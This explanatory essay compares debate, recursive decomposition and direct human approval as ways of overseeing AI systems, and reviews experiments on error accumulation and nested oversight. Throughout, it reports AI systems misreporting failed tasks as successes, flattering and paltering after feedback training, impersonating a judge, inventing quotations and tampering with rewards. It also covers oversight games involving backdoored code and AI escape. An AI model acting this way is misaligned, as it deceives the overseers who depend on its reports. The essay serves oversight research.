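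By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments. Ought (2019) had switched from having them divide up the work of answering questions to having them divide up the work of evaluating experts' answers. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to work out which of two experts was honest and which was malicious. The judge could ask subquestions, which other judges settled in the same way, until a judge chose an answer without asking any more. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), several months of testing hadn't shown that this worked reliably for questions about a text, and participants hadn't developed good strategies on their own.

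Ought (2020) compared trees of different depths. Participants judged single steps in arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews, and one rejected step was enough to reject the whole argument. With no tree beneath the claim, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better with trees of depth 1 and depth 2, across a range of settings.

But participants disagreed a lot about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only one to five steps. The rule for rejecting arguments helps explain this, because if people wrongly reject a valid step 15% of the time, they will reject 56% of valid five-step arguments. Ought expected better results from larger trees, different guidelines and evidence beyond direct quotations. A reader who found no later update asked whether this was the last, since the experiments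 didn't seem very conclusive.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI worked with much larger trees in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), training versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, which were the leaves of the tree. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and continued until one summary was left, usually three levels above the passages. This is a form of amplification in which a fixed rule splits the task.

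People trained the model one node at a time. They either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two, and they judged it only against the text directly beneath it. The reward for one node never affected another, so the training didn't use the kind of indirect feedback that debate does. Working on single nodes saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long in total as the work on one node.

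For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single kind of node. Wu and colleagues weren't surprised, because the final summary reflects the errors from every level.

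The two sets of ratings used different standards, though. Raters at a node never saw the book, so they could give full marks to a faithful summary of a false summary. Raters of the final summaries had read the book and could notice the mistake. So the drop in ratings includes errors that nobody could have seen while judging one node at a time.

Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A main theme of a book, such as growing love or resentment, can also emerge from many small signs that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The top summary could then miss that theme even if every summary in the tree was a good summary of its input.

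Training at the higher levels was also difficult. Models trained on the whole tree did no better than models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary above it. The team's last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggest several causes, such as too little tuning and a poor choice of nodes to train on, and they couldn't rule out a bug or chance.

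They suggest that people agreed less often about which summary was better when the text being summarised was less coherent. This matters for any deep tree because the formulas for noisy trees assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate at every level, but here bad answers lower down also made the judgements above them noisier. More training on the passages usually led to better ratings one level up, which fits Demski's expectation that a tree has to learn from the bottom up.

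The study had no version without a tree for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from depth. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. Current models can take in a whole novel, so they could avoid mistakes like the marriage proposal. A longer context helps less with questions whose relevant facts would fill a library.

### A million steps without a mistake

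The most impressive result with a long chain of steps comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. It asked a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained only a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long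 or had the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, all wrong answers to a step are the same, and the winner needs a lead of k votes. The chance of completing s steps without a mistake is then

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, taking one answer per step would almost never solve the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would solve it 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would solve it 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

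The formula assumes that errors are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never failed on the same step both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds. When the team repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Even one step that the model usually gets wrong can ruin the run, because voting tends to confirm the mistake.

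The puzzle suits this method because each step has a single right move under the strategy, and the model can find it without knowing anything about the rest of the task. The team also knew all the right moves in advance, so it could measure the error rate and use it to choose the number of votes. Developers couldn't do this for a judgement such as which of two research reports is better.

Voting could still work on such judgements if their errors were only random noise. Even at the 17% error rate implied for Lv and colleagues' research reports, requiring a four-vote lead at each step would make an eight-step argument right 98.6% of the time by MAKER's formula. But the formula doesn't account for mistakes that most judges share. Open-ended answers also rarely match word for word, so counting votes requires another judgement about which answers are the same.

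MAKER also didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They left tasks that need new ideas to future work, noting that these are more open-ended and may involve uncertainty that voting can't remove. In preliminary experiments, models split problems up themselves and voted on how to do it. The results were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which still has crisp answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of error correction that fits MAKER's general structure. The theory doesn't cover debate in general, because debaters' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

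### What happens to a mistake in a chain of models

Many systems pass work from model to model without a vote at each step. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a researcher model passes its findings to an analyst, the analyst to a writer, and the writer to a reviewer. Each model receives only the text from the one before it. If the researcher model reports a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, none of the others can look up the true figure. The wrong one then appears in a polished final report with no sign that it was doubtful. The paper recommends placing checks where they stop errors from spreading, instead of relying on someone to detect them at the end.

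*OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far one mistake spreads. The experiment planted an error in the first stage of chains with three to seven stages, run by Claude models. The effect depended on the kind of error:

- If the models had received misleading context or conflicting outputs, or had acted too early, the error spread to every later stage.
- If the instructions had been ambiguous, it affected 0.7 later stages on average in chains of three and 3.7 in chains of seven, because the models partly recovered.
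- If a tool had failed, it never spread, because the model did the calculation again by hand.

The task's answers were checkable, and the paper acknowledges that longer chains have more affected stages partly because they have more stages to affect. The tool failures are the most informative case because the error disappeared at every chain length when the next model could redo the work. People can't redo the work when they judge a summary of summaries without the book, or one step of an argument without the facts behind it.

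In a real chain, errors can also be related. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies a five-step tax problem in which a model classifies a transaction, then decides on the jurisdiction, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer has to account for the tax. A wrong classification can distort all the later decisions. Related errors can leave more answers free of mistakes than independent errors would, but they also make the result depend heavily on the first step. The study always used five steps, so it doesn't show what would happen in a longer chain.

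A chain can lose accuracy even when no step contains an obvious mistake. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) varied what one stage received from the earlier work and kept the rest of the process fixed. It reports losses of up to 40 percentage points, and newer models still had the problem. Some of its tests used mathematics problems, so accuracy can fall even on questions with crisp answers when a stage leaves out something that the next one needs.

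### Oversight passed from model to model

Depth can also mean the number of AI systems between a trusted overseer and the system people want to control. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. A failure at any level breaks the chain, as in a debate tree that needs every leaf to be right.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well models of different strengths oversee each other in four games. They rated the models with Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing. They then used these results to calculate how often a chain with the best number of steps for each game would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

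| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random is already right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap in ability grows.

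Whether more steps help depends on who has the advantage when overseer and opponent are equally able. Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and an overseer plays 400 points better than an equally able opponent. Overseeing the strongest system directly would work 9% of the time. A chain of four steps would work 33% of the time, because each overseer faces a much weaker opponent. With 20 steps, the success rate would fall back to 9%, because there are so many chances to fail. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, a single step is always best.

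All of these are calculations, because the experiments tested only single steps. Engels and colleagues point out that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors either build up or shrink. They also had to instruct the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

### Deeper debates on open-ended tasks

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) compares debate trees of different depths on a task without a crisp answer. The task is to find weaknesses that scientific papers don't admit. Five AI critics each look for one type of weakness, such as poor methods or missing details. Another AI defends the paper, and the critic must then revise or withdraw its claim. If the claim survives and seems to point to a deeper problem, a moderator starts a new debate about a more specific claim beneath it.

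The test set contains 414 papers and 1,905 weaknesses, taken from peer reviews and later papers. *Coverage* is the share of these weaknesses that the system found within its first ten claims, and *precision* is the share of its claims that a language model judged correct.

| Levels of follow-up claims | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| One | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| Two | 37.4% | 22.1% |

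One level of follow-up claims helped a lot, but adding a second found hardly any more weaknesses and nearly halved the precision. For every 10 correct claims, the system made about 15 wrong ones with one level and about 35 with two. The final version therefore stops after one level.

This shows that an AI system can keep making more specific claims after it has run out of true ones. It doesn't directly measure how errors travel up a debate tree, because the follow-up claims are additional results, and the truth of the claim above them doesn't depend on them. In a debate where one sound objection is enough to win, a judge who couldn't tell the 35 wrong claims from the ten correct ones would often reject good work.

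A longer debate isn't necessarily deeper. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared two-turn and four-turn debates on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and found no significant difference, as in earlier experiments. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the problems may have been too simple, since extra rounds should help only with questions that need several levels of argument. The debaters could also use the extra turns to repeat themselves.

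Human judges are even rarer in experiments on depth. Carro and colleagues compared five protocols with people but didn't vary the depth of the debates. The OpenAI team's physics debates used trees and human judges but didn't measure accuracy at different depths. Ought's experiment on movie reviews compared depths with human judges, but it went no deeper than two levels, used claims with known answers, and had no opponent choosing a path through the tree. None of these studies had people judge debates of different depths on questions without crisp answers.

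Such an experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If each level had a 10% chance of reversing the result, debates of depth 1 would be right 90% of the time and debates of depth 4 about 70% of the time. About 60 independent debates at each depth would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Deciding which verdicts were right would be harder, because even an expert panel with much more time might share the judges' mistakes.

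## Direct human approval compared with feedback through a debate

With direct approval, a person looks at the whole answer and accepts or rejects it. A mistake about a subquestion can't affect the answers above it, as it can in a debate tree, and no debater can choose the small question that decides the verdict. But the person has to judge the whole question, which developers wanted to split because it was too hard.

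### An error rate that developers can measure

When developers know the right answers, they can count how often people approve wrong answers or reject right ones. If people misjudge 120 of 400 answers, their error rate is 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points.

Developers learn much less about a tree from a sample of the same size. Suppose judges get 4 of 400 leaves wrong. Their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. An argument that depends on judges getting all 35 of its leaves right would fail 10% of the time at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one. Developers would also need to know how often people draw the wrong conclusion from correct subanswers, and which leaves the debaters will choose once trained.

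The figure for direct approval is also limited to answers like those in the sample. Developers most need approval for questions without an answer key, which are often harder. Training then changes the answers, because the system learns which ones people approve, so they may no longer resemble the sample.

### How large a tree can be before direct approval does better

Suppose direct approval errs on 30% of hard questions. An argument with n leaves that all have to be right fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, so the two methods break even at

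n = ln 0.7 / ln(1 − ε).

Debate and direct approval are equally accurate at about 35 leaves if the leaf error rate is 1%, or about 7 leaves if it is 5%. At 1%, a binary tree of depth 5, which has 32 leaves, does slightly better than direct approval. At 5%, even a tree of depth 3, which has 8 leaves, does worse.

The table gives the break-even point for other error rates. The last two columns are for a debate that follows a single path, where each level has the stated chance of reversing the result.

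| Error rate of direct approval | Leaves, 1% error each | Leaves, 5% error each | Debate levels, 1% error each | Debate levels, 5% error each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 20% | 22 | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 30% | 35 | 7 | 45 | 9 |
| 40% | 51 | 10 | 80 | 15 |

A debate with 45 levels could have trillions of leaves, so it can tolerate many random errors. But if debaters can predict the judge's mistakes and steer towards them, every leaf again has to be right, and the columns for leaves are the better guide.

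The calculation for leaves favours the tree because it ignores mistakes in combining the subanswers. A binary tree with 18 leaves has 17 inner nodes. If people also err 1% of the time at each inner node, the break-even point falls from 35 leaves to 18. The calculation also assumes that someone can split the question into leaves that people judge this reliably.

Other assumptions in the comparison favour direct approval. It treats mistakes as independent, but clustered mistakes would spoil fewer trees. It also ignores redundant evidence, which can let an argument survive some mistakes. Finally, the formula covers only right answers. Suppose half of all answers are wrong because of a single false leaf, and direct approval errs 30% of the time on right and wrong answers alike. If judges make mistakes on 1% of leaves, the break-even point rises to about 90 leaves. The two methods would then have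 the same overall error rate, but the tree would reject 60% of the right answers and accept only 0.4% of the wrong ones.

The debate tree's mistakes may do less harm in training than those of direct human approval. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

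The break-even point is much lower for questions without crisp answers. The experts who judged whole research reports for Lv and colleagues had an error rate of about 17%, assuming their errors were independent. If an argument's leaves were as clear as narrowly defined labels, with an error rate of 3.8% each, the argument would beat the experts' direct judgement only if it had four leaves or fewer.

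Developers can also ask several people to approve the same answer. If seven people each err 30% of the time, independently, their majority errs only 12.6% of the time. An argument with a 1% chance of error at each leaf could have at most 13 leaves to do as well. Adding people helps only if they don't all fall for the same plausible step.

### Wrong answers that win approval

People are more likely to approve a wrong answer if it looks finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines AI agents that fail at a task but report success. In a customer-service test with 1,730 failures, the share falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. In a second test, AppWorld, the share was 75.8% overall.

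Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and reports every success, and a manager approves every report of success. If the agent also reports 13% of its failures as successes, 5% of the approved reports will be false. If it does so for 79% of its failures, 25% will be false. The study measured what the agents reported and did not test whether people believed them. Its results do suggest that checking matters, because agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Those tasks differed in other ways too.

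Training on approval can make misleading answers more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its responses got the top rating for satisfaction, which would have looked like a clear improvement to developers who saw only the ratings. But in a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements.

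A system that flatters people gets higher ratings without giving better answers, and this habit may generalise to other kinds of misbehaviour. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which models went from exploiting people's liking for agreement to tampering with their own reward. They also hypothesise that more capable models could generalise further, to behaving well in training in order to gain power later.

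In the DeepMind team's experiments, Alice learned to impersonate the judge when she trained without a critic. The team also tried the usual way of collecting human feedback on chatbots, showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. The judge was an AI model, and a person might have noticed the impersonation. People may be worse at noticing subtler tricks, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could hardly tell which claims were accurate.

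### Whether a debate asks an easier question

In the discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a reader asked why developers would need anything more complicated than direct supervision in areas where people give good feedback. Marie_DB, who worked on the sketch, replied that a debater can point out many flaws that people can assess but wouldn't have found themselves. In a recursive debate, people also judge only one subclaim, which takes less time and is probably easier. She therefore expected debate to produce good human feedback on more questions than direct supervision would.

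The argument about flaws works well if the judge can check them. Suppose an AI system recommends a tram line and Bob objects that the budget leaves out maintenance. A judge who would never have noticed this can confirm it by looking at the budget. If Bob instead objects that the plan undervalues a park, the judge can't look up the answer and has to weigh the park against faster journeys, as they would without a debate.

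Vague objections can make human approval less reliable than it would be with no objections. Suppose half of all answers are wrong. A judge working alone approves half of the wrong ones and rejects a tenth of the right ones, for an error rate of 30%. Now suppose a critic objects to every answer, and the judge rejects an answer only if the objection seems sound. If the judge misjudges 10% of the objections, the error rate falls to 10%. If the objections are so vague that the judge misjudges 35% of them, the error rate rises to 35%, because the judge catches more of the wrong answers than before but also rejects far more of the right ones.

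A narrower question isn't always easier, and several readers of the sketch raised related doubts. One distinguished between questions whose answers take a lot of work to find and questions with no true answer, where people have to deliberate about what they want. Another thought that major decisions, such as whether to release a new AI system, depend on how a complex world will react, and that a debate can't come close to proving anything about that reaction.

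A third reader doubted that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths, and expected them to compete at manipulating the judge. Marie_DB was also unsure, but she thought honesty had a better chance in a recursive debate than in an ordinary one, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative move instead of burying it among many claims. This protects the judge only if the judge recognises the manipulation once the opponent has isolated it, which is easier with a false quotation than with a loaded comparison.

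For questions of taste, direct approval has an advantage. A traveller who approves a holiday plan knows their own preferences, while a judge who rules on one subclaim for them may not. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debate researcher Julian Michael describes this as a gap between what people ask for and what they want. Someone who only checks whether an AI system followed an instruction can't see what the instruction's writer had in mind. The writer knows what they meant, but may be mistaken about what they really want, and a persuasive system could change their mind about it. A judge's approval, direct or through a debate, doesn't show whether that has happened.

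### Comparisons with a hidden text

Experiments on debate usually compare it with two simpler methods. In *consultancy*, a single AI system or person argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. In *direct answering*, the judge answers the question without help. Neither exactly matches direct approval. Consultancy is closer, but researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, while a real system would usually give the answer it considers best.

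Early experiments in which people debated for one or two turns didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with skilled debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. They debated difficult questions about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read, each with one right and one wrong answer. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the system. Judges reported how confident they were and lost a few points for each extra round, which gave them a reason to stop once they had learned enough.

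| Arguments written by | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Debates between people were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancy. Debate's advantage came from helping judges catch dishonesty. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy, the judge had not drawn out the decisive evidence from the consultant. Judges caught GPT-4 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer. So direct approval may look safer when tested on a system that can't yet mislead people than it will be later.

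More skill might also improve debate. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistaken verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. But a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat, and Michael and colleagues couldn't rule out dishonest strategies that their debaters never found.

Even these questions weren't entirely crisp. Debaters considered the official answer arguable in 10% of cases and wrong in another 3%. The judge's task was to guess which answer the question's author had marked as correct, so everyone at least had the same standard. Michael and colleagues point out that a deployed system would have no such author. It would have to work out what an ambiguous question means from the user's situation and values, which would give debaters a chance to talk the user into a framing that suits them.

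Khan and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 with AI debaters, using both people and models as judges. Michael reports in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate again did better than consultancy when people judged. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters got better at winning, but fell as consultants became more persuasive. Part of the difference came from a gullible AI judge that sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A later study with a better-calibrated judge still found that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

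In all of these experiments, a debate could help simply by showing the judge parts of the text. A developer who can show judges the whole text doesn't need a debate for that.

### Comparisons where the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions each. Some tasks used texts hidden from the judge, but others tested mathematics, logic or general knowledge, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds before judges that were equally strong or weaker. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task.

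Debate compared less favourably with direct answering. When the text was hidden, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but giving the judge the text worked better. On the text-only tasks without a hidden source, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

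Another version comes closer to real approval, because the AI system argues for the answer it would have given anyway. This answer was right 88% of the time on tasks with hidden texts, 84% on other text tasks and 71% on tasks with images. A judge who approved everything would therefore look quite accurate but never catch a mistake. When the AI system argued alone, judges behaved somewhat like this, and found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was often no higher.

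The questions the consultant got wrong also seemed harder than average, since judges were less accurate on them than on randomly chosen questions where a consultant had to defend a wrong answer. If they were harder, approval fails most often on the questions where the system most needs correction.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more recent and studies reward labels directly. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The study scores judges by averaging their accuracy on right solutions and their accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

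Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, and had no significant effect for the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. For the three pairs that benefited, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help, so the benefit didn't come merely from using more computation.

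Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a benefit, judges often stopped checking once a critic had spoken. One judge checked 67% to 82% of the solutions it got right in consultancy, but only 16% to 31% in debate, where it summarised the disagreement instead of working out who was correct. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests debate may not help with questions that lack crisp answers, because a judge may have no way to check the critic.

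The most recent comparison with human judges is by Carro and colleagues. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance, but the judges became more confident.

The groups' different starting accuracies affect the comparison. If the debates had only made people guess again at random, accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, which is half of the improvement. The final figures for debate and consultancy are about nine points apart, but chance could explain that gap because the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between the groups.

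Participants' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read debates about the statement they judged, and found that 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But participants were that confident in only 27.6% of the verdicts.

AI judges without an implanted belief started with much higher accuracy, and debate often failed to improve it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 6 points after debate and 8 after consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

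All of these experiments used questions with an answer key, though Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and had no domain experts check them. The debates were also shallow, lasting a few rounds, and the judge read the whole exchange and gave a verdict on the whole answer. The experiments therefore test whether people benefit from hearing an opponent, but not Marie_DB's other claim, that a verdict on a single subclaim can stand in for a verdict on the whole answer.

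### A written critique before approval

As a middle option between unaided approval and a full debate, developers can give the judge one written critique and then ask for approval as usual. This is a debate tree of depth one. The critic picks a possible flaw, and the judge decides whether it is real and whether it defeats the answer. The process ends there, so errors can't build up over further levels.

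One critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing all the rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts in the pairs that benefited from debate. The study cites earlier findings that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics.

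The DeepMind team trained with this arrangement, and it closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on the correct answers. The critic had to train alongside Alice, because fixed critics gave results no better than approval alone. In preliminary experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. He had learned to please the judge, as Alice does under direct approval. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

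Letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped when the judge was weaker, but made no difference with the normal judge. The team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. Accuracy then held up best with both the criticism and Alice's reply, less well with the criticism alone, and worst with neither. Training with the weakened judge and Alice's reply reached almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and one critique. The debates with extra turns still weren't good, as Bob invented quotations and Alice answered in bold type and capitals.

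Obfuscated arguments remain a problem for this method too, because the critic can't say where the flaw is.

### Approval of each step

Another option is a chain of direct judgements, in which a judge approves each step of a solution or plan separately. Whether errors build up depends on how developers use the verdicts. Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps. If developers reject any solution with a rejected step, 18% of correct solutions will fail. If each verdict affects only the reward for its own step, 1% of the steps get the wrong reward, however long the solution is. The feedback is also more specific than a single verdict on a whole debate.

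Direct human approval takes more human time than debate. In an argument with 1,000 steps, a person has to judge all 1,000, while a single path through a binary tree over the same steps has only about ten levels. With direct approval, the person doesn't have to trust a debater to pick the right path, but also gets no help finding the flaw.

Writing an answer in numbered steps isn't enough to get this benefit. The DeepMind team asked Alice to write her solutions in short numbered steps, but the judge still ruled on the final answer. Her accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format distracted her from the mathematics. The judge never approved individual steps, so we can't infer much from this result about how well such approval would work.

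Stepwise approval also limits a system to steps that people understand, which would have ruled out some of AlphaGo's moves. A plan can also go wrong even when every step looks acceptable. A transport official might approve twenty small, reasonable cuts to a bus timetable and then discover that one district no longer has a bus. To prevent that, someone has to judge the timetable as a whole.
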